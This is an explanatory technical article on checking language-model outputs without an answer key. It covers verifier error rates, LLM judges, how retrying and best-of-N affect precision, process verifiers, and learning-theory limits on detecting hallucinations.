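# Checking language-model outputs for truth without an outside oracle: what a verifier's rejections can establish

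## What does it mean to check an answer without an oracle?

Language models are sometimes wrong, and their wrong answers read much like their right ones. People who use model outputs in bulk, to answer customers, write software or train the next model, want an automatic check that accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. This is simple with an answer key, because the check can compare each output to the key. It is harder when there is no answer key, expert or stronger model to determine what is true, which is the more common case outside benchmarks. The check then has to rely on something else. Three candidates are symbolic constraints and proof, running code, and learned checkers, which are statistical models trained to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

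Most of what follows uses one small example. A user asks a language model about a loan, and the answer makes three claims: that the monthly payment on a loan of 10,000 at 6% a year over 12 months is 860.66, that an accompanying Python function computes this payment, and that a named bank charged 6% in March 2019.

### The terms

- The generator is the language model whose output is under check. Here it is the model that wrote the loan answer.
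- A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output, such as a script that recomputes the payment and compares it with the figure in the answer.
- A rejection signal is a verifier's refusal of an output. If the answer had put the payment at 883.33, the script would refuse it, and the developer could withhold the answer, ask the model again, or drop the answer from training data.
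- An oracle is a source whose verdict counts as the truth. For the bank's rate, that might be the bank's own rate list for March 2019.

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong output or refusing a correct one. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering over statutes, compared a language-model judge with human raters on answers by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The judge and the raters both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both refused 27.1%. The judge also accepted 0.9% that the raters called wrong and refused 10.8% that the raters called right. If the raters are treated as the oracle, 28.0% of the answers were wrong and 72.0% were right. The judge's false acceptance rate (the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts) was then 0.9 out of 28.0, or about 3%. Its false rejection rate (the share of correct outputs that a verifier refuses) was 10.8 out of 72.0,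 or 15%. Its precision (the share of accepted outputs that are correct) was 61.2 out of 62.1, or 98.6%. The judge was strict because it tended to refuse answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified.

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if a share p of the outputs that get the score p are correct, so about eighty of a hundred answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, write this as Pr[g = 1 | w = p] = p for every p, where w is the score from a "weak" verifier that takes few resources to run and g is the verdict of a "strong" one, such as a careful human inspection. Calibration alone does not make a verifier useful. A verifier that gave each of the legal answers a score of 0.72 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell one answer from another. A useful verifier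 also needs sharpness, which is how often its scores lie near 0 or 1. In the scheme of Kiyani and colleagues, a system accepts answers that score above a high threshold, rejects those below a low one and runs the strong check on the rest, so a verifier whose scores cluster in the middle avoids few strong checks.

The false acceptance rate, the false rejection rate, precision and calibration are all defined using g, because each describes how a verifier relates to an oracle. The human raters of the legal answers could serve as the oracle only because every question came with an official answer and the relevant documents. Without an oracle, a verifier can still give verdicts, but we have no direct way to know how good they are.

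Most verifiers in everyday research use rely on an oracle, even when they are called "automatic". *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used four: an exact match against the reference answer, a tool that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a small language model that is given the reference answer and outputs yes or no, and a run of the generated program against test cases. These verifiers depend on reference answers and test cases that someone had to supply.

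### The closed model as judge

When no reference answers are available, teams usually send the question and answer to a stronger model and ask for a verdict. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, attribute the popularity of such judges to their agreement with human judgments, flexibility, scale and low cost. The 2023 study that made the method standard reported that GPT-4 judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time (Ayyagari 2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable*). The judge is often a proprietary model behind a paid interface, and a team that treats its verdicts as the truth is using it as a closed-API oracle. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either take the judge's output as ground truth or patch it with heuristics, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts.

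But the verdict is still only another model's output. An 80% match with human preferences is an average over questions people had already looked at, and a preference for an answer doesn't establish that it is true. For a new answer, the team has few ways to check how the model reached its verdict. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The closed model's provider billed for a substantial amount of hidden reasoning but never returned it, so a fluent justification gave no assurance that the stated reasons had produced the decision.

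The provider can also update or withdraw the model without notice, and verdicts can vary even when the version stays the same. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs, with the model version constant and the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, between 0.13% and 9.7% of the verdicts flipped. For the main judge in the study, this noise largely averaged out, and its top-ranked models stayed the same in all ten runs. This averaging is less helpful to someone who uses a rejection signal, because the signal acts on one answer at a time.

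Finally, a judge can share the generator's mistakes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described judges that worked a mathematics problem themselves and made the same error as the answer they were grading. A language-model judge may still be a good verifier, as the legal figures suggest, but it is a poor oracle because measuring its error rate requires something other than the judge itself.

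### The older form of the question

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program test as having two parts. One part sets up the inputs and calls the code, and the other, the test oracle, checks the result. To test a function max(a, b), the first part supplies two numbers and the second checks that the function returned the larger one. The right result is obvious for max, but a tester may not know it for a program that forecasts the weather or values a portfolio, since people wrote the program to find it out. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) uses the term "test oracle problem" for the challenge of distinguishing correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input.

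William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced by DevelopSense, a software-testing site, he wrote that testing requires an "external mechanism" for checking output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, or informal descriptions of the requirements. Barr and colleagues define a ground truth G that always gives the right answer, though they note that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. An actual test oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is right by G, which means its false acceptance rate is zero. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right by G, which means its false rejection rate is zero. A practical oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete.

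Their survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. In 317 of them, the oracle is a formal specification, such as the textbook payment formula for the loan function. In 245, the tester derives it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relation between outputs. For example, doubling the loan must double the payment, whatever the payment is. In 76, the oracle is implicit, such as the rule that a crash is wrong for almost any program. The remaining 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output.

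Language models have not solved the problem. Chu and colleagues reviewed 178 publications on model-written tests and concluded that feedback from compilers and test runs helps make the tests executable, but that getting the expected values right remains an open challenge. A test that expects the loan function to return 883.33 will compile and run whether or not that value is correct.

The software version of the problem is easier in one respect. A program exists for somebody's purpose, and Barr and colleagues allow for the view that a human's judgment of it is correct by definition. On that view, the loan function should round up if its owner says so. But what a bank charged in March 2019 doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

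### What makes a check external

People use Howden's word "external" to mean different things. Here, a check is external if it can reject the generator's answer for reasons that do not depend on what any similar model would answer.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles such as the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and graph colouring, where no two connected points may share a colour. In one condition, GPT-4 criticised its own answers and tried again. In another, a small program judged the answers. For the Game of 24, it simplified the proposed expression with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and checked whether the result was 24. For the graphs, it checked each connection in turn. Self-criticism lowered performance in most of the domains,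 largely because the model kept rejecting valid solutions, while using the program raised performance. Most of that gain remained when GPT-4 received no detailed feedback and was just sent the same prompt until the program passed an answer.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may well criticise their own answers better. But self-criticism still differs in kind from the SymPy check, which rejects an expression that equals 23 no matter how many models evaluate it as 24.

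A different model does not by itself count as external under this definition, although the literature often calls one external. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a generator that developers repeatedly retrain on its own outputs. In each round, the current model generates data, an "external" verifier (a human or a better model) rejects some of it, and the developers retrain the model on the rest. The paper models this process as linear regression with true parameter θ*. A ball of radius r around a centre θ_c represents the verifier's knowledge, and the verifier accepts a data point (x, y) when |y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c, where σ_c allows for noise.

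In the short run, this can help a good deal. An image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits drew clearer ones after 40 rounds with the filter, but degenerated without it. In the long run, though, the estimate converges to θ_c, not θ*. A stricter verifier (a smaller r) changes the speed of convergence but not the value the estimate converges to. Rejections therefore bring in information from outside the generator, but that information is whatever the verifier holds, including its errors. If the verifier is a closely related model that makes the same error about what banks charged in 2019, its rejections will not correct that error.

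*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) sets a requirement close to the definition here, which it calls "verification independence". The signal has to come from a channel separate from the one that generates the text. But the paper accepts two sources for such a channel, outside facts and the model's own internal state, for example its entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words). The internal state is hard to game because no standard training objective optimises it, but it is a doubtful source because it is a fact about the model. A model that learned a wrong interest rate from its training data can produce that rate with very little entropy.

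### Consistent, up to specification, or true

Even an external check may establish less than a user hopes. An answer can be internally consistent, meet a specification, and be true of the world, but not all of these hold in the loan example.

Consistency means that the parts of an answer, or several answers to the same question, do not contradict each other. If the text gives the payment as 860.66 and the function returns 860.66, the answer is consistent so far. If the model had instead charged a flat 6% on the whole sum in both places, both would give 10,600 divided by 12, or 883.33, and the answer would be just as consistent.

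A specification is the formal statement, constraint or test that an output has to satisfy. For a loan with equal monthly payments it is M = P·i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n), where P is the sum, i the monthly rate and n the number of months. With P = 10,000, i = 0.005 and n = 12, this gives 860.66, so the flat-rate answer fails. The verdict is reliable only if the specification is the right one. If "6% a year" is the effective annual rate, after compounding, the payment is 859.93, and a checker can't determine by arithmetic which rate the user meant.

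The sentence about the bank is true only if it matches what the bank did. It can be consistent with the rest of the answer, break no rule of finance, and still be false because the bank charged 7%.

The three candidates can check different parts of this answer. Symbolic constraints and proof can derive 860.66 from the formula and, with more work, show that the function follows the formula for every valid input, but they can't derive the bank's rate from axioms. Running the code can test whether the function returns 860.66 and how it handles other loans, but it also provides nothing to compare the bank's rate with. A learned checker, such as a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations), can score all three claims, including the one about the bank. That score depends on what the model learned in training and on the labels used to train the probe, so the only candidate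 that can assess the claim about the world is also the one whose independence is most in doubt.

The simplest way to check the claim about the bank is to look up its rates. A rate list from March 2019 is an external source, and fact-checking systems work from such records. Even then, a learned model usually does the reading. *R2VC* (2026) retrieves passages and gives each one, along with the claim, to a classifier that estimates whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Records can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that relied on reference answers were too lenient on 5 of 624 answers and too strict on 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but answers often failed to match only because the reference left something out. If the bank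 never published its rates, or nobody kept the list, the claim about March 2019 is still either true or false, but a checker has only logic, code and whatever a model has stored to test it with.

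## How far can an accepted answer be trusted when the verifier makes mistakes?

The probability that an accepted answer is correct depends on how often the generator is right, as well as on the verifier's error rates. Knowing that a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones is therefore not enough to calculate it.

### From error rates to precision

Let p be the generator's accuracy, r the verifier's false rejection rate and f its false acceptance rate. A share p(1 − r) of all answers is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

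precision = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f].

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions about loans and gets 400 right, and the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 360 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so 86% of the accepted answers are correct. If the questions are harder and the generator gets only 50 right, the same verifier accepts 45 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are correct.

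The formula is easier to use with odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − r)/f, which is 9 for this verifier. Odds of 2 to 3 become 6 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19. False acceptances matter more here than false rejections, because halving f would raise the multiplier from 9 to 18, while eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 10. If f is zero, every accepted answer is correct, however weak the generator, and false rejections only lead to extra tries.

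The language-model judge reached 98.6% precision on legal answers partly because GPT-4o, which generated them, was right 72% of the time. If the generator had been right 5% of the time, a judge with the same error rates would have had 58% precision.

### Retrying until something passes

Systems commonly respond to a rejection by sampling another answer, repeating until the verifier accepts one. On a single question, an answer accepted after several rejections is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first try, because each try is a fresh sample. If a = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f is the chance that a try ends in acceptance, the chance of accepting a correct answer on try k is (1 − a)^(k−1) · p(1 − r). Summed over all k, this gives p(1 − r)/a, which is the precision formula again. Retrying does require more samples. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the average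 number of tries as 1/a, which is about 2.4 for the generator with p = 0.4 and about 7 for the one with p = 0.05.

In this argument, r and f are the rates for that one question, which can differ greatly from the verifier's average rates. If the generator usually makes the mistake of charging flat-rate interest, and the verifier makes the same mistake, the verifier will accept nearly every wrong answer to that question.

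Across many questions, retrying does lower precision. Take 1,000 questions, half of them easy (p = 0.8) and half hard (p = 0.05), with r = f = 0.1 for both. On the first try the verifier accepts 370 answers to easy questions, of which 97% are correct, and 70 answers to hard ones, of which 32% are correct. Overall, 87% of the accepted answers are correct. The questions left for a second try are mostly hard, and the share of hard ones grows with each round, so answers accepted in later rounds are less likely to be correct.

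| Try | Answers accepted on this try | Correct among these | Correct among all accepted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 156 | 72% | 83% |
| 3 | 77 | 53% | 80% |
| 4 | 51 | 40% | 77% |
| 5 | 40 | 35% | 75% |
| No limit | | | 65% |

With unlimited retries, every question ends with an accepted answer, so half of the accepted answers are to hard questions, up from 16%. Precision is then the plain average of 97% and 32%, or 65%. The system delivers more correct answers, about 647 instead of 383, but wrong answers rise from about 58 to 353.

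A developer who checks a sample of first attempts and finds 87% of the accepted answers correct might label every accepted answer "87% likely to be right". That label is accurate if the system makes only one attempt per question. If the system retries after a rejection, the label is 22 points too high on average, and 52 points too high for an answer accepted on the fifth try. Retrying changes the mix of questions behind the accepted answers, even though the verifier's error rates on each kind of question stay the same. The developer therefore has to measure accuracy on answers produced the way users will receive them, and it helps to record which try each answer came from.

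The same drop appears with real model outputs. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) simulated verifiers with chosen error rates on repeated answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For 500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with f = 0.25 and r = 0.05, their results imply that about 77% of the answers accepted on the first try were correct. After enough retries to settle every question, this share had fallen to 63.1%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which the model usually gets right, it fell only from about 94% to 90.3%.

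Meir and colleagues mainly study how to use a limited number of tries. They prove that if r + f is below 1, a system gets the most correct accepted answers per try by attempting each question once per round and dropping questions once an answer is accepted. With 500 tries for the 500 MMLU-Pro questions, this yielded correct accepted answers to 44.2% of them, against 29.5% for a system that stayed on each question until an answer passed. With enough tries, both systems reached the same 63.1%. A better order reduces the number of tries needed, but the verifier's mistakes still limit how many questions end up with correct accepted answers.

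### When passing programs are wrong

Repeated sampling of code made this ceiling urgent. By 2024 many researchers hoped that a cheap model could match an expensive one if it wrote enough programs and kept one that passed the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined this hope with two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, and other researchers had written much larger test suites for the same tasks. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

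One such program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It also rounded them down to integers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, and this share was close to linear in single-try accuracy across several model families. Retrying can raise a model's accuracy no higher than the share of its accepted programs that are correct. For several of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy, so no number of samples would let them match it. The models are now old, but for any pair, if a strong model's first answer is right more often than a weak model's accepted answer, more tries by the weak model won't close the gap.

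Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or one minus precision, which is different from f. A weaker generator has a lower p, so its false positive rate in this sense would be higher even if the tests caught the same fraction of its errors. Their result therefore doesn't show that weak models write errors that are harder to detect. It also depended heavily on a subset of tasks with poor tests.

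They then asked how many tries are worth making if a wrong program does harm. A correct accepted program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and finding no accepted program earned 0. They deducted nothing for computing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model.

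If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, accepting an answer with probability q of being right earns q − c(1 − q) points on average. This is positive only if q is above c/(1 + c), which is 50%, 67%, 80% and 89% for penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 8. In the mixed example, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 87% on the first try to 72%, 53% and 40% on the next three. The best limit is therefore three tries for a penalty of 1, two for a penalty of 2, one for a penalty of 4 and none for a penalty of 8.

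The real tasks were similarly split, with models solving many of them nearly every time and others hardly ever. Later tries therefore went mostly to tasks on which a passing program was likely to be wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues summarised the HumanEval data as 58% easy tasks with 0.87 accuracy and 42% hard tasks with 0.13 accuracy, with no false rejections and f = 0.25. These values give a precision of 84% on first tries and 72% with unlimited retries. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose more gradually and the best limit on retries was often much higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

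Their tests were also written by people, and the study was designed so that the tests never rejected a correct program. Tests written by a model can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. How good a test suite has to be is a question about running code in general.

### Error rates belong to a pair

So far we have assumed that f and r are fixed for a given verifier. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much f and r vary. They had 15 language models, GPT-4o and 14 open models, each check answers from all 15 on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. All the problems had reference answers, but the verifiers didn't see them. Each verifier read the problem and the proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave a verdict.

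The false acceptance rate depended strongly on which model wrote the answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak generator, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the gap does not come from the strong model failing on different problems. They attribute the difference to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models' solutions contain contradictions or arithmetic errors that a reader can spot. When a strong model misses a case early on, the rest of its solution is consistent with the mistake, which makes it harder to spot.

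False rejections varied more with the difficulty of the problem than with the generator. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so on hard problems they often rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. In the hard group, the verifier's own solution was wrong in 39.1% of the false rejections.

At f = 0.83, acceptance multiplies the odds that the strong generator's answer is correct by at most 1.2, even if the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Suppose the strong generator is right 80% of the time and the weak one 40%. Acceptance would then raise the strong generator's figure to at most 83% and the weak one's to at most 68%. The weak generator gains more because its errors are easier to catch, but its accepted answers are still wrong more often because it makes so many more errors. The results of Zhou and colleagues are therefore compatible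 with those of Stroebl and colleagues.

Checking answers can still narrow the accuracy gap between models. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B. Filtering both models' answers with GPT-4o reduced the gap to 2.5 points. But a stronger verifier did not always help more. With strong generators, and on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o improved accuracy by about 0.1 or less, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did about as well.

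A developer who switches to a better generator should therefore expect the old error rates to be wrong, and the old value of f to be too low. The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025. Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend when they added models trained for long reasoning and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, so there is little reason to assume that newer generators' errors are easier to detect.

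Some experimenters now set the verifier's error rate to study its effect. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) builds artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs in a calibration set, and compares them with no filter and with real test suites. At those rejection rates, acceptance would multiply the odds that a program is correct by at most 1.3, 2 and 4 respectively. These rates too were measured on a particular set of programs, and another generator's wrong programs could pass more or less often.

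### Picking the highest score among N

A system can also use a verifier's scores without a threshold. In best-of-N sampling, the generator produces N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is convenient because the amount of computation is known in advance and the N samples can run in parallel. But the system always returns an answer, even if all N are wrong, so best-of-N alone gives no rejection signal.

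Dorner and colleagues compare it with accept-or-reject, in which the system samples answers until one scores above a threshold. They use the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots, for every possible threshold, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, 1 − r, against the share of wrong answers that it accepts, f. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one. They prove that on a given question, the accuracy of either method depends only on p and the ROC curve.

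For two samples the best-of-N result is simple. Both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the verifier picks the right one with probability AUROC. Accuracy is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p) · AUROC. The verifier with r = f = 0.1 gives only yes or no, so its AUROC is 0.9 if ties count as half. With p = 0.4, best-of-2 is right 59% of the time. An accept-or-reject system that also uses two samples on average is right 73% of the time. (To get down to two samples, it lets about one in seven refused answers through at random.)

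The difference comes from how the two methods use their samples. Best-of-2 draws a second answer even when the first was good, and stops at two even when both were bad. Accept-or-reject stops after a good first answer and continues after two bad ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that accept-or-reject is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. An answer with a higher score is then always at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score. If the curve is not concave, the very highest scores can go to wrong answers, and sampling more can then make the result worse.

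With unlimited samples, the two methods reach the same accuracy. That accuracy depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left end, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes. This slope is the odds multiplier (1 − r)/f for the top-scoring answers. If it is 9, a generator with p = 0.4 can reach at most 86%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

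Accuracy with only a few samples, by contrast, depends on the other end of the curve, which shows how well the verifier picks out the worst answers. Since the two ends can have different shapes, results with few samples do not predict results with many. Dorner and colleagues saw this in experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at first, but a gap appeared between them with more samples. Accept-or-reject beat best-of-N with the same amount of compute on both GSM8K and a second mathematics benchmark, though its lead disappeared as the number of samples grew.

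Because the curve matters so much, one response is to improve the scores. Dorner and colleagues averaged five scores per answer to get a finer scale. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all make a verifier better, and that the improvement carries over to best-of-N selection in long tasks with tools. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the loss from imperfect selection also depends on coverage, meaning how well the generator's samples include the good answers.

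Best-of-N also makes the verifier's scores less calibrated, for the same reason retrying does. When the system samples one answer per question, answers scored 0.9 come mostly from easy questions. If it instead samples many and returns the highest-scoring one, more of the answers scored 0.9 come from hard questions, so fewer than 90% of them will be right.

The limit may carry over to training. Dorner and colleagues prove that if developers reward a model for each answer that passes a fixed threshold, and gradually remove the penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy converges to the output of accept-or-reject filtering. A model trained this way would produce the same share of wrong answers as there is among the answers the filter accepts.

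### Checking one step at a time

All these methods wait for a complete answer. A process verifier scores an unfinished one, so the system can drop a bad derivation after the second line. This can greatly reduce the number of calls to the generator. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a generator that writes random zeros and ones when the only valid output is a row of D zeros. If the system checks only complete strings, it needs 2^D · D calls on average to produce the valid one, or about 21 million for D = 20. With a perfect check after each symbol, it needs an average of 2D calls, or 40.

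Real process verifiers are far from perfect, and one remedy is to let the system backtrack. Botta and colleagues trained a small verifier on the activations of a model that completes strings of brackets. When the verifier rejected the output, the system erased the last few symbols and generated them again. On prompts chosen because the model had failed on them, accuracy rose from 33% to 92%. The gain was smaller on 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, where errors fell from 240 to 179. In a more realistic task, CodeLlama wrote test cases for Python functions, and backtracking raised the share of distinct correct cases from 66.0% to 71.4%. Replacing the verifier's scores with random ones gave a share of 66.3%, so the gain came from the verifier rather than from rewriting alone.

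The theory in that work assumes a perfect process verifier. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the scores are slightly off. Ideally, the score of an unfinished answer is the probability that the generator will turn it into a valid one. Suppose every string of the letters a and b is valid, and the verifier scores a string 10% too high whenever it ends in a. A system that chooses each letter by these scores writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters, but in a string of 10,000 it means about 238 extra a's, nearly five times the normal random variation. Every string is still valid, but the system no longer samples them in the right proportions.

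In another example, the verifier's scores are correct but arrive one step late. They don't help choose the next step, so a system that only moves forward does no better than one without a verifier. A late score can show that the previous step was bad, but only a system that can undo that step can use this information.

The VGB algorithm builds an answer by randomly adding or removing steps. It adds a given step with a probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the score of the extended answer, and it removes the last step with a probability proportional to the current score. If all the step scores are within a constant factor of the ideal ones and the check on the finished answer is exact, the distribution of finished answers converges to the correct one. The number of moves grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, and the basic version may need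 several runs before it ends on a finished answer. In an experiment with Python test cases, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than the forward-only method, with no clear difference in the types of values, but it generally needed more computation.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that without an exact check of the finished answer, the system cannot converge to the right distribution, although backtracking still keeps step errors from building up with length. In the loan example, the system could recover if a process verifier misjudged several lines of the derivation, provided that something checks the final payment without error. If that final check accepts a tenth of the wrong payments, the precision formula applies to the finished answers as before.

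## Can a checker learn what is false from correct examples alone?

A learned checker's error rates depend on the examples its developers trained it on. True statements are easy to collect in bulk from textbooks, encyclopaedias and official records. Statements labelled as false are scarcer, because someone or something has to identify them as false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that learning what is false from true statements alone is, in a strict sense, usually impossible, and that it becomes possible once the checker also sees labelled falsehoods.

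### The detection game

Their model is a game between a detector and an adversary. It starts with a countable set of statements, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a countable list of candidate sets. Each candidate contains exactly the statements that would be true in one possible world. The adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, as the truth. It also picks a set G, which represents everything a language model can output. The language model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

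The adversary then reveals the members of K one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every member must eventually appear. After each example, the detector may check whether finitely many statements of its choice belong to G, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It can also look up which statements belong to which candidate, but it gets no feedback on its guesses. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses, whatever K, G and order the adversary chose, even if it can't tell when it has made its last mistake.

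### A case where every detector fails

Let statement n be "the bank charged 6% in its nth month". The candidates for K are the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, where the bank charged 6% for some number of months and then stopped, and the set of all natural numbers, where it never stopped. The model outputs the claim that the bank charged 6% in every month, so G is the set of all natural numbers, and the model hallucinates if the bank ever stopped.

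The adversary shows the detector statement 1 and repeats it until the detector outputs "hallucinates". If the detector never does, the adversary repeats 1 forever. K is then {1}, the model's claims about all later months are false, and the detector is wrong at every step. If the detector outputs "hallucinates", the adversary moves on to statement 2 and repeats it until the detector outputs "hallucinates" again, then moves on to 3, and so on.

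If the detector stops outputting "hallucinates" at some number n, then K is {1, …, n} and the detector wrongly clears the model forever. Otherwise the adversary works through all the numbers, so K is the set of all natural numbers and the detector wrongly flags a correct model infinitely often. Questions about G don't help, because the answer is "yes" for every number in both cases.

The argument goes back to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied a learner that sees sentences from an unknown language and has to work out which language it is. A collection of languages is identifiable in the limit if a single learner eventually settles on the right language, whichever one in the collection it is and whatever order the examples come in. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) recounts Gold's proof that no learner can do this for a growing chain of finite sets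 plus their union, which is what the bank's candidates are.

A learner without negative examples can distinguish two languages even if one is a subset of the other. With only those two candidates, it can guess the smaller one until it sees an example from outside it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) therefore overstates Gold's result when it explains it by saying that such a learner cannot distinguish them. The bank collection can't be learned from correct examples alone because it has infinitely many candidates below the largest one, and some finite candidate always fits the examples seen so far.

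In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a collection is identifiable if and only if every candidate L has a "tell-tale", a finite subset T of L such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. The set {1, …, 12} is its own tell-tale, but the set of all natural numbers has none, because any finite T has a largest member m, and {1, …, m} contains T. Removing the set of all natural numbers would make the collection identifiable, since the learner could always guess the numbers up to the largest one seen.

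### Why detection is as hard as identification

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a collection allows detection in the limit exactly when it is identifiable in the limit. To prove one direction, they build a detector from an identifier. At step t, the detector treats the identifier's current guess as K and searches the first t statements for one in G but outside the guess. Once the identifier has settled on K, if G contains a false statement, the search will find one after finitely many steps.

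The other half builds an identifier from a detector. At step t, the identifier takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack an example seen so far. It runs the detector on each remaining candidate as though the candidate were a model's output, and guesses the first one that the detector does not flag as hallucinating. A candidate that lacks some member of K is discarded when that member appears. A candidate that contains all of K and more always fits the examples, but the detector eventually flags it. K itself passes both tests. Only finitely many candidates come before K in the list, so from some point on the guess is always K.

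Producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable collection of infinite sets, an algorithm that sees only true examples can eventually output only new true statements. It may do so by producing only a narrow part of the true set K. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that generating every unseen statement in K and no false ones is again possible only for identifiable collections, at least for a broad class of generators that includes current language models. A model could therefore learn to be truthful from true examples even where no detector could confirm from the same examples that it is truthful.

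### What labelled falsehoods change

In the second version of the game, the adversary lists every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector can output "hallucinates" once it sees a statement that is labelled false and belongs to G, and clear the model until then. This never causes a false alarm if G lies inside K. If G contains a false statement, that statement will eventually appear with its label. For a bank that stopped after month 12, the label "false" on statement 13 is enough for the detector to conclude that the model hallucinates. The strategy works for every countable collection and does not use the true examples.

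The detector needs correct labels. If one of a truthful model's statements were mislabeled "false", the detector would always classify that model as untruthful. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible with noisy negative examples. Errors among the true examples can be just as serious. For the related task of generating true statements, *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) identifies collections for which the task becomes impossible if the examples include a single false statement.

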